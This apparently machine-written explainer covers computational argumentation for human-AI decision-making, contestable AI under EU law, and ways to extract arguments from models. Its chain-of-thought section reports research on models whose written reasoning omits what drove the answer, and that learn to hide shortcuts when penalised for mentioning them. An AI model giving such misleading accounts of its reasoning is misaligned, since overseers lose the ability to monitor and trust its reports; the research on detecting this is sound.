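# Joint human-machine reasoning with arguments that people can inspect, challenge and change

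## How people and machines can reason with the same arguments

In joint human-machine reasoning, a person and a computer system reach a decision by working on one shared set of explicit arguments. Either side can add an argument or object to one, and the decision follows from the arguments that survive these objections. The approach comes from computational argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that represents arguments and the conflicts between them in a form a computer can evaluate. Researchers have proposed this approach for work such as medical prescribing and the peer review of scientific papers, where someone has to be able to question a recommendation before acting on it.

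### The drug, the objection and the test

A decision-support system recommends drug X for a patient because the patient's symptoms match condition Y, which X treats. The doctor objects that the patient's record shows reduced kidney function, which is a contraindication (a condition that makes the drug unsafe). A new laboratory test then shows that the kidneys are working normally, so the objection no longer holds and the recommendation is acceptable again.

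The recommendation and the objection follow an example by Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*. The test result gives the case the same structure as a textbook example in Caminada (2008), *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*. In that example, the first argument is that Ralph goes fishing because it is Sunday. The objection is that it is Mother's Day, so he visits his parents instead, and the reply is that his parents are away on holiday.

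An *argument* is a claim together with the reasons offered for it. The case contains three:

- **A:** Prescribe X, because the symptoms match Y and X treats Y.
- **B:** X is unsafe for this patient, because the record shows reduced kidney function.
- **C:** The recorded kidney problem no longer holds, because today's test came back normal.

An argument *attacks* another when it counts against it, and *supports* it when it counts in its favour. B attacks A, and C attacks B. A hospital guideline that recommends X for condition Y would support A. An *argument graph* is a diagram, or the data structure behind it, with arguments as nodes and attacks and supports as links.

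Even in this example, someone has to decide where the arrows go. Vasileiou and colleagues split the system's side into two arguments, one that the symptoms match Y and one that X treats Y effectively, and they direct the contraindication at the second. That target is slightly odd, because weak kidneys block the step from "it works" to "give it to this patient" but do not stop X from treating Y. Combining the two arguments into A, as above, avoids the problem but hides a detail that a doctor might want to see.

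### Working out which arguments stand

The usual method for deciding which arguments to accept goes back to *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). The paper defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation that lists which of them attack which. The framework leaves out everything else about the arguments, including their subject matter.

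An argument A is acceptable with respect to a set of arguments S if S can defend it, meaning that for every argument that attacks A, some member of S attacks that attacker. Dung presents this as a formal account of an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best".

Caminada describes a simple procedure that applies the idea to a finite graph:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
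2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers all stand rejected, then return to step 2. Stop when nothing changes, and mark whatever remains as undecided.

Here is the procedure on the drug case, run afresh each time somebody adds an argument.

| Arguments present | Attacks | Result | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | A accepted | Prescribe X |
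| A, B | B on A | B accepted, A rejected | Do not prescribe X |
| A, B, C | C on B, B on A | C accepted, B rejected, A accepted | Prescribe X |

In the first row, nothing attacks A, so step 1 accepts it. In the second row, nothing attacks B, so step 1 accepts B, and step 2 rejects A because B attacks it. In the third row, only C has no attackers, so step 1 accepts C and step 2 rejects B. Step 3 then accepts A because its only attacker, B, has been rejected. Researchers say that C *reinstates* A.

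Dung reaches the same answer with a function $F$ that takes a set of arguments and returns every argument the set defends. Applying $F$ repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives $F(\emptyset)=\{C\}$, then $F(\{C\})=\{A,C\}$, then $F(\{A,C\})=\{A,C\}$ again. The smallest set that $F$ leaves unchanged is the *grounded extension*, which amounts to the most cautious set of conclusions the graph allows.

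Between the first row and the second, the system withdrew a conclusion because new information made it no longer reasonable. Nobody found a mistake in A; X still treats Y, and the symptoms still match. Logicians call reasoning that can withdraw conclusions in this way *non-monotonic*. In classical logic, by contrast, an extra premise can never remove a conclusion.

The procedure also deletes no arguments, so B stays in the graph after its defeat. If the laboratory phones an hour later to say that it mixed up two samples, that is a fourth argument, D, which attacks C. Now D stands, C falls, B stands again and A falls again, without the doctor having to repeat the original objection. An argument that nobody has answered stands whenever it was made, so the order of arrival doesn't affect the result. If the test had come back before the doctor opened the record, the graph and its labels would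 be the same.

The procedure cannot start if every argument in the graph has an attacker. This happens if two kidney tests from the same morning disagree, and each is a reason to distrust the other. Step 1 then accepts nothing, so both tests, the doctor's objection and the recommendation remain undecided. Dung also defined a less cautious option, the *preferred extension*, which is a largest possible set of arguments that contains no internal conflict and defends all its members. This graph has two preferred extensions. One includes the normal test and supports prescribing X, and the other includes the abnormal test and supports withholding it. For a prescription, the cautious answer seems better because it leaves the decision open, and the graph shows that the disagreement between the tests should be settled first, by repeating the test.

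The direction of an attack can matter as much as its existence. In the table, B attacks A but A does not attack B, because the fact that X treats Y is no reason to doubt a kidney reading. If the person who built the graph had made the attack mutual, A and B would both have been undecided in the second row, and the doctor's objection would have left the recommendation unsettled instead of overturning it.

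Dung's original frameworks contain only attacks between arguments. *On the acceptability of arguments … 25 years later*, a retrospective on Dung's paper, describes how later researchers added support and weights. In weighted argument graphs, each argument gets a number instead of the label used in the procedure above, and this requires a different calculation.

### Whether people draw the same conclusions

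A shared graph is of little use if the doctor and the procedure reach different conclusions from it. In *Reasoning on conflicting information*, Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022) compared people's judgments with the theory's predictions. They tested 130 students at the University of Luxembourg, 45 of whom saw three arguments arranged like A, B and C. The students first drew the attacks as arrows, and got about 83 per cent of them right on their own and 89 per cent after talking in small groups. When they then judged each argument, the most common answers were to accept A, reject B and accept C, as the theory predicts.

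Argument A was the hardest for the students to judge. Their first, individual answers about it did not differ reliably from an even split between accept, reject and undecided, and a clear pattern emerged only after group discussion. The students were also instructed to accept an argument unless another gave reason to reject it, and to ignore what they already knew about the subject. So the study is better evidence that people can follow Dung's rule than that they use it unprompted.

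People also seem to keep some doubt about an argument after an attack on it has been defeated. Scheffers, Bex and Brinkhuis (2026), in *Empirically Testing Explanation Preferences in Computational Argumentation*, describe an earlier experiment by Rahwan and colleagues in which confidence in an argument fell when it was attacked and only partly recovered when another argument defeated the attack. Dung's theory treats an argument reinstated in this way the same as one that was never attacked. In the drug case, the doctor's remaining doubt may well be more sensible, because tests can be wrong and the kidney problem was recorded for some reason.

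People differ even more when they evaluate larger graphs. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, used twelve frameworks of three to eight arguments. Some participants followed a simple strategy that the grounded extension predicts very well. Others used a more demanding strategy that fits a different rule, CF2, which can give verdicts even when arguments attack each other in a closed loop. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, found that participants' own knowledge also affected how they read the arguments and the links between them, and they argue for models that include support and degrees of belief.

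The procedure is therefore a fair first approximation of how people weigh a short chain of objections, but designers cannot assume that a doctor who looks at the graph will reach the same labels as the computer.

### Understanding, challenging and influencing

In the drug case, understanding the machine's reasons, challenging them, and influencing the outcome are three separate abilities, though discussions of explainable AI often treat them as one.

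Suppose the system explains that it recommends X because the patient has Y and X treats Y. The doctor understands this reason but can't challenge it, because the screen has nowhere to enter the patient's kidney problem. A comment box would let the doctor report this contraindication, but the challenge has no effect if the software only files the note or generates a polite reply and still recommends X.

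A person can also influence the outcome without engaging with the system's reasons. A doctor who ignores the screen and prescribes another drug changes what happens to this patient, but argument A remains accepted in the system and available to the colleague who takes over the night shift.

In the design that Vasileiou and colleagues propose, the doctor's objection enters the same graph that produces the recommendation. A *solver*, the program that labels the arguments, then recomputes the status of every argument. The doctor can read A to see the reason for the recommendation and add B to challenge it, and the recomputation updates the advice. The doctor can still be overruled, as happens when the test result comes in and the system recommends X again. Even then, the doctor had influence, because the advice would have stayed changed if nobody had produced a good answer to the objection.

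The authors contrast this with most current explanation methods, which describe a decision after an opaque model has made it. Some of these methods let a user ask what would happen if an input were different, but according to the authors, even these let the user only explore the model's reasoning, not revise it.

Reasoning together in this way depends on the system displaying the reasons it used. A *faithful explanation* states what produced the decision, rather than telling a plausible story afterwards. If the system recommended X because doctors at this hospital usually order X, and a separate component then wrote the sentence about condition Y, the doctor could refute that sentence without changing the recommendation.

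People can make two kinds of error when deciding whether to trust a machine. *Over-trust* is following the machine when it is wrong, as when a doctor gives X to a patient whose kidneys cannot take it because the machine recommended it. *Under-trust* is rejecting the machine when it is right, as when the doctor still refuses to give X after a sound test has cleared the patient. Readable reasons alone do not prevent either error. Yu, van der Torre and Markovich observe in *Thirteen Challenges in Formal and Computational Argumentation* that users tend to go along with a chatbot's logic when it gives them a finished answer, and that chatbots often present falsehoods as facts.

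### From decision support to language models

Researchers wanted people to be able to argue with their software before the current generation of AI. In the early 2000s, Girle, Hitchcock and colleagues wrote in *Decision Support for Practical Reasoning* that good advice, besides drawing on expertise, should be easy for the decision maker to understand, give access to the information and thinking behind it, and allow discussion of any unusual details. Without such discussion, they wrote, advice becomes "authoritarian rather than authoritative". They called the alternative joint deliberation between the person and the system, and they wanted interfaces that let users "second-guess" the program and even alter it.

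Prescribing was also one of their examples, and they chose it because it is easy. Only a few factors affect the choice of a drug, such as efficacy, side effects, interactions, contraindications and cost, and only a few drugs are candidates, so a programmer can list the pros and cons of each in advance. They contrast this with a school leaver deciding what to do next, or a government deciding economic policy, where nobody can say beforehand which considerations will matter.

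Modgil's 2017 workshop paper, *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, proposed dialogues in which people and AI systems would reason together about ethical questions, so that human values could inform the machine's conclusions. Modgil drew on psychological work suggesting that people reason better in discussion than alone. One application he imagined was a teaching tool called E-Clinic, which would question medical students about diagnoses and treatments as a senior doctor does on a ward round. He acknowledged that computers of the time did not understand ordinary language well enough for this. In the meantime, he proposed giving both sides templates for common kinds of argument, each with standard questions for testing it.

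Dietz, Kakas and Michael (2022) made a more general case in *Argumentation*, proposing argumentation as the "calculus" of human-centric AI, as classical logic is for computer science. People could question and contest the conclusions of such systems and have them explained. The systems would also adapt their conclusions when new information arrived, where conventional solutions often break down. The same year, in *Abstract Argumentation for Hybrid Intelligence Scenarios*, Ho, de Boer and colleagues surveyed 21 research projects on human-machine teams to see how often they might need argumentation. Fourteen had to deal with conflicting information, and Ho and colleagues judged that Dung's frameworks could model ten of those, including a calendar assistant that has to explain why it moved a meeting. Such conflicts are therefore common in at least one research network, but the survey did not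 test whether argumentation would handle them better than other methods.

In all these proposals, somebody still had to write the arguments. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, have removed much of that labour. Vasileiou and colleagues start from this change in their 2026 paper, and in its subtitle they call for agents that "reason with us, not for us". A language model can extract claims, reasons and attacks from ordinary text and draft new arguments on request. In the drug case, it could read the patient's notes and the prescribing guideline and write A without a programmer listing the relevant factors first. It could also turn a doctor's typed sentence about kidneys into B and attach it in the right place. Two recent systems described in the paper, Argumentative LLMs and ArgRAG, already build graphs from text and let users add, remove, strengthen or weaken arguments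 and see how the result changes.

In the paper's system, a language model proposes arguments and the links between them, and a separate solver computes which arguments stand. The solver always gives the same output for the same graph. This division makes the explanation much more faithful, because the graph the doctor sees is the one that determines the recommendation. But the model's choice of arguments remains as opaque as anything else a language model does, and the solver cannot detect arguments the model left out.

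This position paper by Vasileiou and colleagues proposes a design but reports no trial of it. They acknowledge that today's prototypes work only in constrained settings, and they cite work in which language models did well on separate steps of preparing an argument but worse when each step depended on the one before. An early error can therefore reach the doctor as a seemingly sound result. If the model misreads the notes and invents a kidney problem, the solver will accept B, reject A and advise against X, even though every step of its calculation is correct. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore want each argument to carry a pointer to the passage it came from, so that the doctor can open the record and see that it contains nothing about the kidneys.

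## Deciding what users must be able to do

The doctor in the drug case could understand the machine's reasons, challenge them and influence the outcome. If a hospital just copied those three abilities into a contract, nearly any product with a comment box would seem to offer them. A requirement is useful only if it comes with a test that a bad system would fail. One such test here is to enter a valid contraindication and see whether the advice changes.

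*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts that a system needs before anyone can challenge it effectively. In the paper, *contestation* means an objection made with grounds, and *redress* means the correction that follows when the objection succeeds.

### The parts of a contestable system

The scheme has five parts:

- a *model*, which turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a refusal;
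- an *explanation method*, which gives the reasons for one output or describes how the model works in general;
- *grounds*, the reasons that the challenger puts forward;
- a *correction method*, which changes the system's decision-making when a challenge succeeds;
- a *channel of interaction*, through which the two sides exchange all this.

In the drug case, the argument graph and its solver are the model, and the displayed graph is the explanation. The kidney reading supplies the grounds, recomputing the graph makes the correction, and the screen where the doctor enters the objection is the channel.

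Without an explanation, people can object to a result but have to guess what went wrong. If they give no grounds for objecting, the system has no way to distinguish a mistaken refusal from one the person simply dislikes, so it has to either ignore or accept every complaint. Without a method for correcting what the software does, a bank employee can agree that a loan applicant is right and still be unable to grant the loan. And without a channel for responding, the applicant may have a good reply to the bank's reasons but no way to send it, for example because the refusal came from a no-reply address.

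Even the model can be unavailable to the people handling a complaint. Phone companies and banks often buy credit scores from another firm, so a customer who complains to the phone company is arguing with people who can't inspect the model, let alone change it.

Grounds come from the challenger, so they are the only part the designer can't build. But the designer can make them easier or harder to supply. A challenger can usually give better grounds on a form that accepts a letter from an employer than on one with a drop-down menu of four complaints.

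The scheme is more useful as a checklist than as a blueprint. It comes from a position paper, and Leofante and colleagues acknowledge that combining existing techniques into a complete contestable system will take considerable engineering. They reviewed earlier research and found proposals to make systems open to challenge from the start, but no technical means of doing it.

### Challenging the result, the reasoning or the model

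The paper uses the example of a bank that decides loans by three rules to show what a challenge can target. The names are added here for ease of reference.

1. **Continuity rule:** an applicant who is employed and has no career breaks counts as continuously employed.
2. **Approval rule:** an applicant who is continuously employed gets the loan.
3. **Refusal rule:** an applicant who is not continuously employed doesn't get the loan.

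In logical notation:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\forall X\,[\mathit{emp}(X)\land\neg\mathit{breaks}(X)\rightarrow\mathit{continuous\_emp}(X)]\\
&\forall X\,[\mathit{continuous\_emp}(X)\rightarrow\mathit{loan}(X)]\\
&\forall X\,[\neg\mathit{continuous\_emp}(X)\rightarrow\neg\mathit{loan}(X)]
\end{aligned}
$$

The continuity rule doesn't apply to an applicant who has a job but has taken career breaks, so the system can't establish that she has been continuously employed. It treats what it can't establish as false, a convention called *negation as failure*, and the refusal rule then turns her down. In classical logic, the same rules wouldn't determine whether she is continuously employed or whether to refuse her, because the continuity rule gives one way of counting as continuously employed and doesn't exclude others. An explanation that printed the three rules but not the convention would therefore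 omit a step that led to her refusal.

She can challenge the *output*, which is the refusal itself. She can do this without an explanation, but having one helps a great deal. In the paper's example, an applicant who learns that her career breaks caused the refusal can reply with evidence that her employer encouraged her to take them for training. Without the explanation, she would have no reason to send that evidence.

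She can also challenge the *reasoning in this case*. Suppose her breaks were parental leave. She accepts that the bank may require continuous employment but denies that parental leave interrupts it. To make this objection, she has to see how the continuity rule and the refusal rule were applied to her application. The explanation can be *local*, covering only her case, but it has to be faithful. Otherwise, she could win the argument about parental leave and still not get the loan.

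The third target is the *model as a whole*. Somebody might object to the approval rule, arguing that steady employment alone doesn't show that a person can repay. Or a regulator might notice that the continuity rule makes no allowance for breaks and suspect that it disadvantages parents. Neither objection depends on a particular applicant, and both need a *global* explanation, one that covers the model's behaviour across all cases.

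Leofante and colleagues suggest correcting the continuity rule by adding exceptions for training and parental leave. The model's only inputs are whether the applicant has a job and whether she has taken breaks, which don't distinguish parental leave from a year spent travelling. To apply the exceptions, the bank would also have to ask why she took the breaks. The new rule would apply to every later applicant, so the correction would be global even though one person's case prompted it.

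The paper excludes objections to the input, such as "I have never taken a career break", because correcting the data doesn't require changing the model. Designers still have to let people make these objections, because a wrong entry may be the easiest error for an applicant to prove, and Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected.

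### Why influence scores and advice on reapplying are not enough

Many explanation tools, including the widely used LIME and SHAP, list the input features that influenced a decision, with a number for each. For the refused applicant, the list would put career breaks at the top. She would learn which fact counted against her, but not why it did.

Suppose two banks refuse her and each sends a list with career breaks at the top. The first uses the rules above. The second has found that people with career breaks tend to earn less, and it uses breaks to estimate her income. Her best reply to the first bank is that her job stayed open throughout her leave, so her employment never stopped. That reply wouldn't work on the second bank, but a payslip could. The two lists are identical, so she can't tell which reply to send. Leofante and colleagues make the same point about software that sorts texts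 by topic or mood. A feature list can show which words mattered but not how the software got from them to its answer.

Another common form of explanation, the *counterfactual*, describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. If the person can make that change, researchers call it *actionable recourse*. For example, a bank might tell an applicant to pay off a credit card and apply again in six months.

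This can help someone who mainly wants the loan, but it assumes that the refusal was right. Leofante and colleagues object that such methods ignore the possibility that a decision is wrong, for instance because the data behind it were incorrect or incomplete. They also point out that the methods don't allow follow-up questions or show the steps that led to the result. In the loan example, the methods can't even offer useful advice, because the loan would be approved only if the applicant hadn't taken the breaks to have a child, and that can't be changed now.

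Some explanation methods also give very different explanations to people with nearly identical inputs. One applicant might then learn about the career breaks while her colleague learns about something else, so only one of them has anything to challenge.

Better explanations are harder to produce for some models than for others. The loan model consists of readable rules, so the bank can show the ones it used. A large neural network has no such rules, and rules that another program extracts from it may not describe what the network does. A system called FIND offers one partial way around this. Users of a text classifier see a word cloud for each of certain internal units and can switch off any that seem to respond to the wrong things, after which the model is trained further without them. This lets users challenge the model as a whole without readable rules, but it would be of little use to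 a loan applicant.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When an organisation makes such a decision because a contract requires it, or because the person has explicitly consented, Article 22(3) gives that person at least the right to have a human at the organisation intervene, to express their point of view, and to contest the decision.

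Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Lenders therefore can't escape the rules by buying scores from someone else. But Article 22 doesn't apply if a person at the bank makes the decision, as long as that person's involvement rests on real reflection, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The applicant may therefore lose the GDPR right to contest the result if a loan officer really does argue the case through with the machine.

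A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what the organisation has to explain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the firm has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how, and can challenge the decision. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, and *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that a detailed description of every step isn't either. A bank that showed an applicant an argument graph with two hundred nodes might therefore also fail to meet the requirement.

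The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Leofante and colleagues consider this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, too limited. But the firm must also describe the procedure it actually applied, so sending only counterfactuals would probably not meet the requirement.

The EU's AI Act adds two duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them in use, which includes being able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. Anyone who believes the decision significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.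 Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that a human makes with the machine's help. It does not include a right to contest the decision.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* still gives. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the high-risk rules through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, delays to technical standards and guidance were behind the decision. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, sets these dates:

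| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14), for uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight (Article 14), for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Explanation of individual decisions (Article 86), for most Annex III uses | 2 August 2026, unchanged |

The date for Article 86 is unchanged, but the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Read literally, this means that a private bank could install a scoring system in 2027, leave its design unchanged, and never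 have to give its customers an explanation under the AI Act. If the drug recommender is high-risk only because it is a medical device, it falls under Annex I, which Article 86 doesn't cover, so patients would have no right to an explanation under that article either.

The GDPR may also change under a separate package, the Digital Omnibus. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the European Commission's proposal would mean Article 22 was no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) said the member states' first draft appeared to drop that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their position on 21 October, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported a day later that they were heading into negotiations on the final text. Article 22(3)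 remains unchanged until those negotiations finish. A designer who wants people to be able to challenge decisions made jointly by a person and a machine will have to go beyond what these articles require.

### Professionals, applicants and regulators

Professionals such as doctors and loan officers use the system many times a day, know the subject, and can stop a bad decision before it takes effect. They need a way to overrule the machine, and they need to see the reasons for the case in front of them quickly. Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether inspecting and correcting a machine's arguments might take longer than doing the work alone.

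The person affected usually deals with the system once, after the decision, and may know nothing about lending or medicine. But they know their own circumstances, including facts the system did not collect. They need a short explanation in ordinary language and somewhere to send a reply.

An auditor or regulator looks for patterns across thousands of cases, and so needs records and a view of the whole model. The AI Omnibus partly meets this need. The amended Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents about a system, in accessible language and a machine-readable format, through the market surveillance authority.

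One explanation can't satisfy all three, as the Austrian case shows. According to the Court of Justice of the EU, a court in Vienna asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose. The expert listed the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value that the firm gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the firm should also supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. An auditor could use this material, but most customers could not. Disclosing it would also expose what the firm regards as trade secrets, and possibly other people's data. The Court of Justice decided that the customer should get an intelligible account, and that the firm should give any material it wants to protect to the regulator or a court, which decides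 how much of it she may see.

The applicant and the auditor can also want different corrections. Suppose a sympathetic loan officer overrides the refusal and grants the loan to the applicant who took parental leave. That satisfies the officer and the applicant, but the continuity rule stays the same, and unless the officer records the reason, the auditor sees only another approved loan. The auditor would prefer a change to the rule, but the applicant might have to wait months for it. A system that serves both needs to make the exception now and record the reason where somebody responsible for the rule will see it.

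Leofante and colleagues mention that a customer and a regulator might both challenge the same bank, but their scheme covers only two parties, and they leave such cases to future work. The scheme therefore doesn't specify whose challenge should prevail if the customer and regulator disagree.

### Who has to find the errors

A right to challenge can make the people a system harms responsible for finding its mistakes. They have to notice that something is wrong, work out what, gather evidence and persist. People with little time, money or confidence will do this least, and they may well have the most to complain about.

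Very few people would go through what the Austrian customer did over a phone contract. The data protection authority sided with her, and so did a court in October 2019, in a decision that became final. Dun & Bradstreet gave her no further information, yet the City of Vienna refused to enforce the decision on the grounds that the firm had already told her enough. She sued again, and the second court saw clear indications that the firm's information was false, because it showed her to have very good credit while the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the first judgment, and then only on how the Vienna court should interpret the law.

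Leofante and colleagues review several replies. Some researchers propose that representatives bring challenges for the people affected, or that groups bring them jointly, as in a class action. This spreads the burden, but an error still has to affect someone before anyone challenges it. Others would involve the people affected in designing the system, and add safeguards, quality checks and outside oversight, so that fewer errors affect people. This puts more of the work on the organisation, but no design team will think of every reason for a career break.

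A sensible division of the work depends on who can see the error. Only the applicant knows why she stopped working, so she has to tell the bank, but the bank can ask her before it decides. No individual applicant could detect a bad rule by comparing refusal rates for people who took parental leave with those for everyone else, but the bank can do this from its own records, without waiting for complaints.

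The objection is therefore strong against an organisation that relies only on complaints to find its errors, but much weaker if the organisation also searches for them. Organisations have some incentive to rely on complaints alone. Leofante and colleagues cite user studies suggesting that the chance to contest a decision can affect how fair people think an AI system is. If so, a bank might earn goodwill from an appeals process that rarely corrects anything. The requirements below therefore include one that applies even if no user takes action.

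| Requirement | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation gives the reasons that produced the decision | Change a fact that the explanation treats as decisive, and rerun the case | The decision stays the same, with no new reason to account for it |
| People can challenge the data, the result and the reasoning | Submit one valid objection of each kind | The form has no place for one of them |
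| A sound objection changes the outcome | Enter an objection that independent experts have accepted | Staff record it and thank the sender, and the decision stands |
| An unsound objection doesn't change the outcome | Enter an objection that has no bearing on the case | The system gives way |
| An auditor can challenge the model as a whole | Plant a biased rule and ask an auditor to find it | The auditor can see only individual decisions |
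| The organisation looks for errors itself | Count the errors it found before anyone complained | Every known error came from a complaint |

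## Putting the machine's reasoning into arguments

Unlike the bank's loan model, most current AI systems have no readable rules, so developers must get the arguments another way. They can take the text a language model writes while working on a problem, translate a trained network into an argument graph, or have a language model write arguments for and against an answer and use a separate calculation to make the decision. The test for each method is whether refuting a displayed argument would affect the process that produced the decision.

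### Using the model's own written reasoning

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call *chain-of-thought*. Developers now also train *reasoning models* to produce a long working text before every response. This text is the easiest source of arguments to obtain, since it already exists and can cover any subject. In the drug case, it might consist of three sentences: the symptoms match Y, X treats Y, so prescribe X. A program could split the text into claims and reasons and link them.

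A model's answer may not depend on the reasoning it writes out. Nobody can yet read a model's reasons directly from its internal workings, so researchers look for inconsistencies in its behaviour. They may plant a hint in a medical question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the model switches to B and gives only medical grounds for it, the written reasoning has left out what drove the answer. Researchers may also ask two questions that should have opposite answers, and see whether the model gives the same answer to both with a different justification each time. Or they may edit the reasoning by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same after a mistake in a crucial step, that step probably played no part in it.

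Reasoning models do better on such tests than older models, but they don't pass them reliably. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found their written reasoning generally more faithful than that of other models, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study of three reasoning models, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, that also found them substantially more faithful. That study used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which exploits a model's tendency to agree with the user. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) report in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* that Chen and colleagues (2025) found that chain-of-thought fails to mention factors that affect the output.

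Omission rates vary between systems. *Lie to Me* reviews earlier research which found that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and type of reasoning. A text can be accurate in everything it mentions and still omit a key factor, and how often this makes a model hard to monitor varies sharply between model families. The rate also depends on whether one examines a reasoning model's working or its final answer, because the two can diverge. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies this divergence. Training can also make omissions more common. If developers penalise a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, it may learn to stop mentioning them while still taking them.

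A developer looking for faults can still learn a lot from this text, because any shortcut it mentions is worth knowing about. But it is a poor basis for a challenge, because refuting it may change nothing, and the doctor can't refute a factor that the text omits.

### Translating a trained network into a graph

The second method starts from the network's internal calculations. *SpArX* (2023) applies it to *multi-layer perceptrons*, a basic kind of neural network made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted signals from the layer before it and turns the total into a number called its activation.

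Such a network looks a lot like a weighted argument graph. If every neuron is an argument, a connection with a positive weight is a support and one with a negative weight is an attack. Each argument's strength equals its neuron's activation, so the translation is exact. But the graph is as large and tangled as the network, which makes it nearly useless to a reader.

SpArX therefore shrinks the network first by merging each group of neurons that respond alike into one neuron. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, describe a version that averages the weights of the connections coming into a group and adds up the weights of those going out. Suppose two neurons have activations of 0.9 and 0.7 and support the output with weights of 2 and 1. Together they contribute 2.5. A merged neuron with an activation of about 0.8 and a weight of 3 contributes 2.4, so the error is small. The error grows as the neurons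 in a group differ more.

The abstract of *SpArX* argues for looking inside the network because an explanation can match a network's inputs and outputs without matching how it works. Compressing the network can bring the same problem back. Peacock, Mansi and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, illustrate SpArX with a tiny network that sorts iris flowers by species. SpArX reduces its five hidden neurons to two arguments, and the outputs barely change. But one neuron with an activation of 1.00 ends up inside an argument with a strength of 0.0001.

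That is an extreme case, and the results on four datasets were better. When they compressed the networks by half, between 64 and 73 per cent of the ten most influential arguments remained in the top ten. At 90 per cent compression, about half remained on three of the datasets and three quarters on the iris data. Compression preserved the influence of individual attacks and supports less well. These networks had only one or two hidden layers.

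In deeper networks, the errors accumulate from layer to layer. Kim and Lee recalculate the activations after compressing each layer so that the next layer can compensate. In a network with 20 hidden layers, trained on breast cancer data, this cut their measure of output error by about a fifth, from 0.0131 to 0.0104. The mismatch inside the network fell only from 0.434 to 0.408.

Even a perfect compression would leave the doctor with an argument called something like "layer 1, cluster 2", which has a strength and a set of links but makes no claim that anyone could dispute. A word cloud of its inputs can suggest what it responds to, but the reader has to guess the rest. The graph is also a copy, so correcting it doesn't change the original network until someone makes the change there too. SpArX suits an engineer who wants to study a small network, but it offers very little to a patient or to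 anyone using a large language model.

### Having a model write arguments and a formula decide

The third method doesn't try to recover the model's reasoning. It replaces the last part of it with a calculation that people can check. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built such a system, called ArgLLM for short, to judge whether a claim is true or false. It works in four steps:

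1. Generate arguments. A prompt asks a language model for one short argument supporting the claim, and another asks for one attacking it. If the model finds nothing convincing on one side, it should return "N/A". The graph can stop there, at depth 1, or the model can go on to support and attack each of its own arguments. At depth 2 the graph has seven nodes, including the claim.
2. Assign base scores. A second prompt casts the model as an analyst, who rates each argument from 0 to 100 per cent for its accuracy and its bearing on the claim. The claim itself either starts at a neutral 0.5 or gets a score from the model as well.
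3. Calculate. A fixed formula, DF-QuAD, raises the claim's score if the support outweighs the attack and lowers it if the attack is stronger.
4. Read off the verdict. A claim that ends above 0.5 counts as true.

One example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model supported it with an argument that the works had been controversial, which it scored at 0.85. The attacking argument, scored at 0.70, begins "Without access to precise historical records", which sounds more like a disclaimer than a reason to think the claim false. The claim's final score was 0.75, so the system classified it as true, while direct questioning and chain-of-thought both produced "false".

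The arguments changed the claim's score only slightly here. If the claim had started at a neutral score, arguments scored 0.85 and 0.70 would have moved it only to 0.575. It must have started at about 0.7 to end at 0.75, so the model had already rated the claim as probably true, and the graph contains no reason for that rating.

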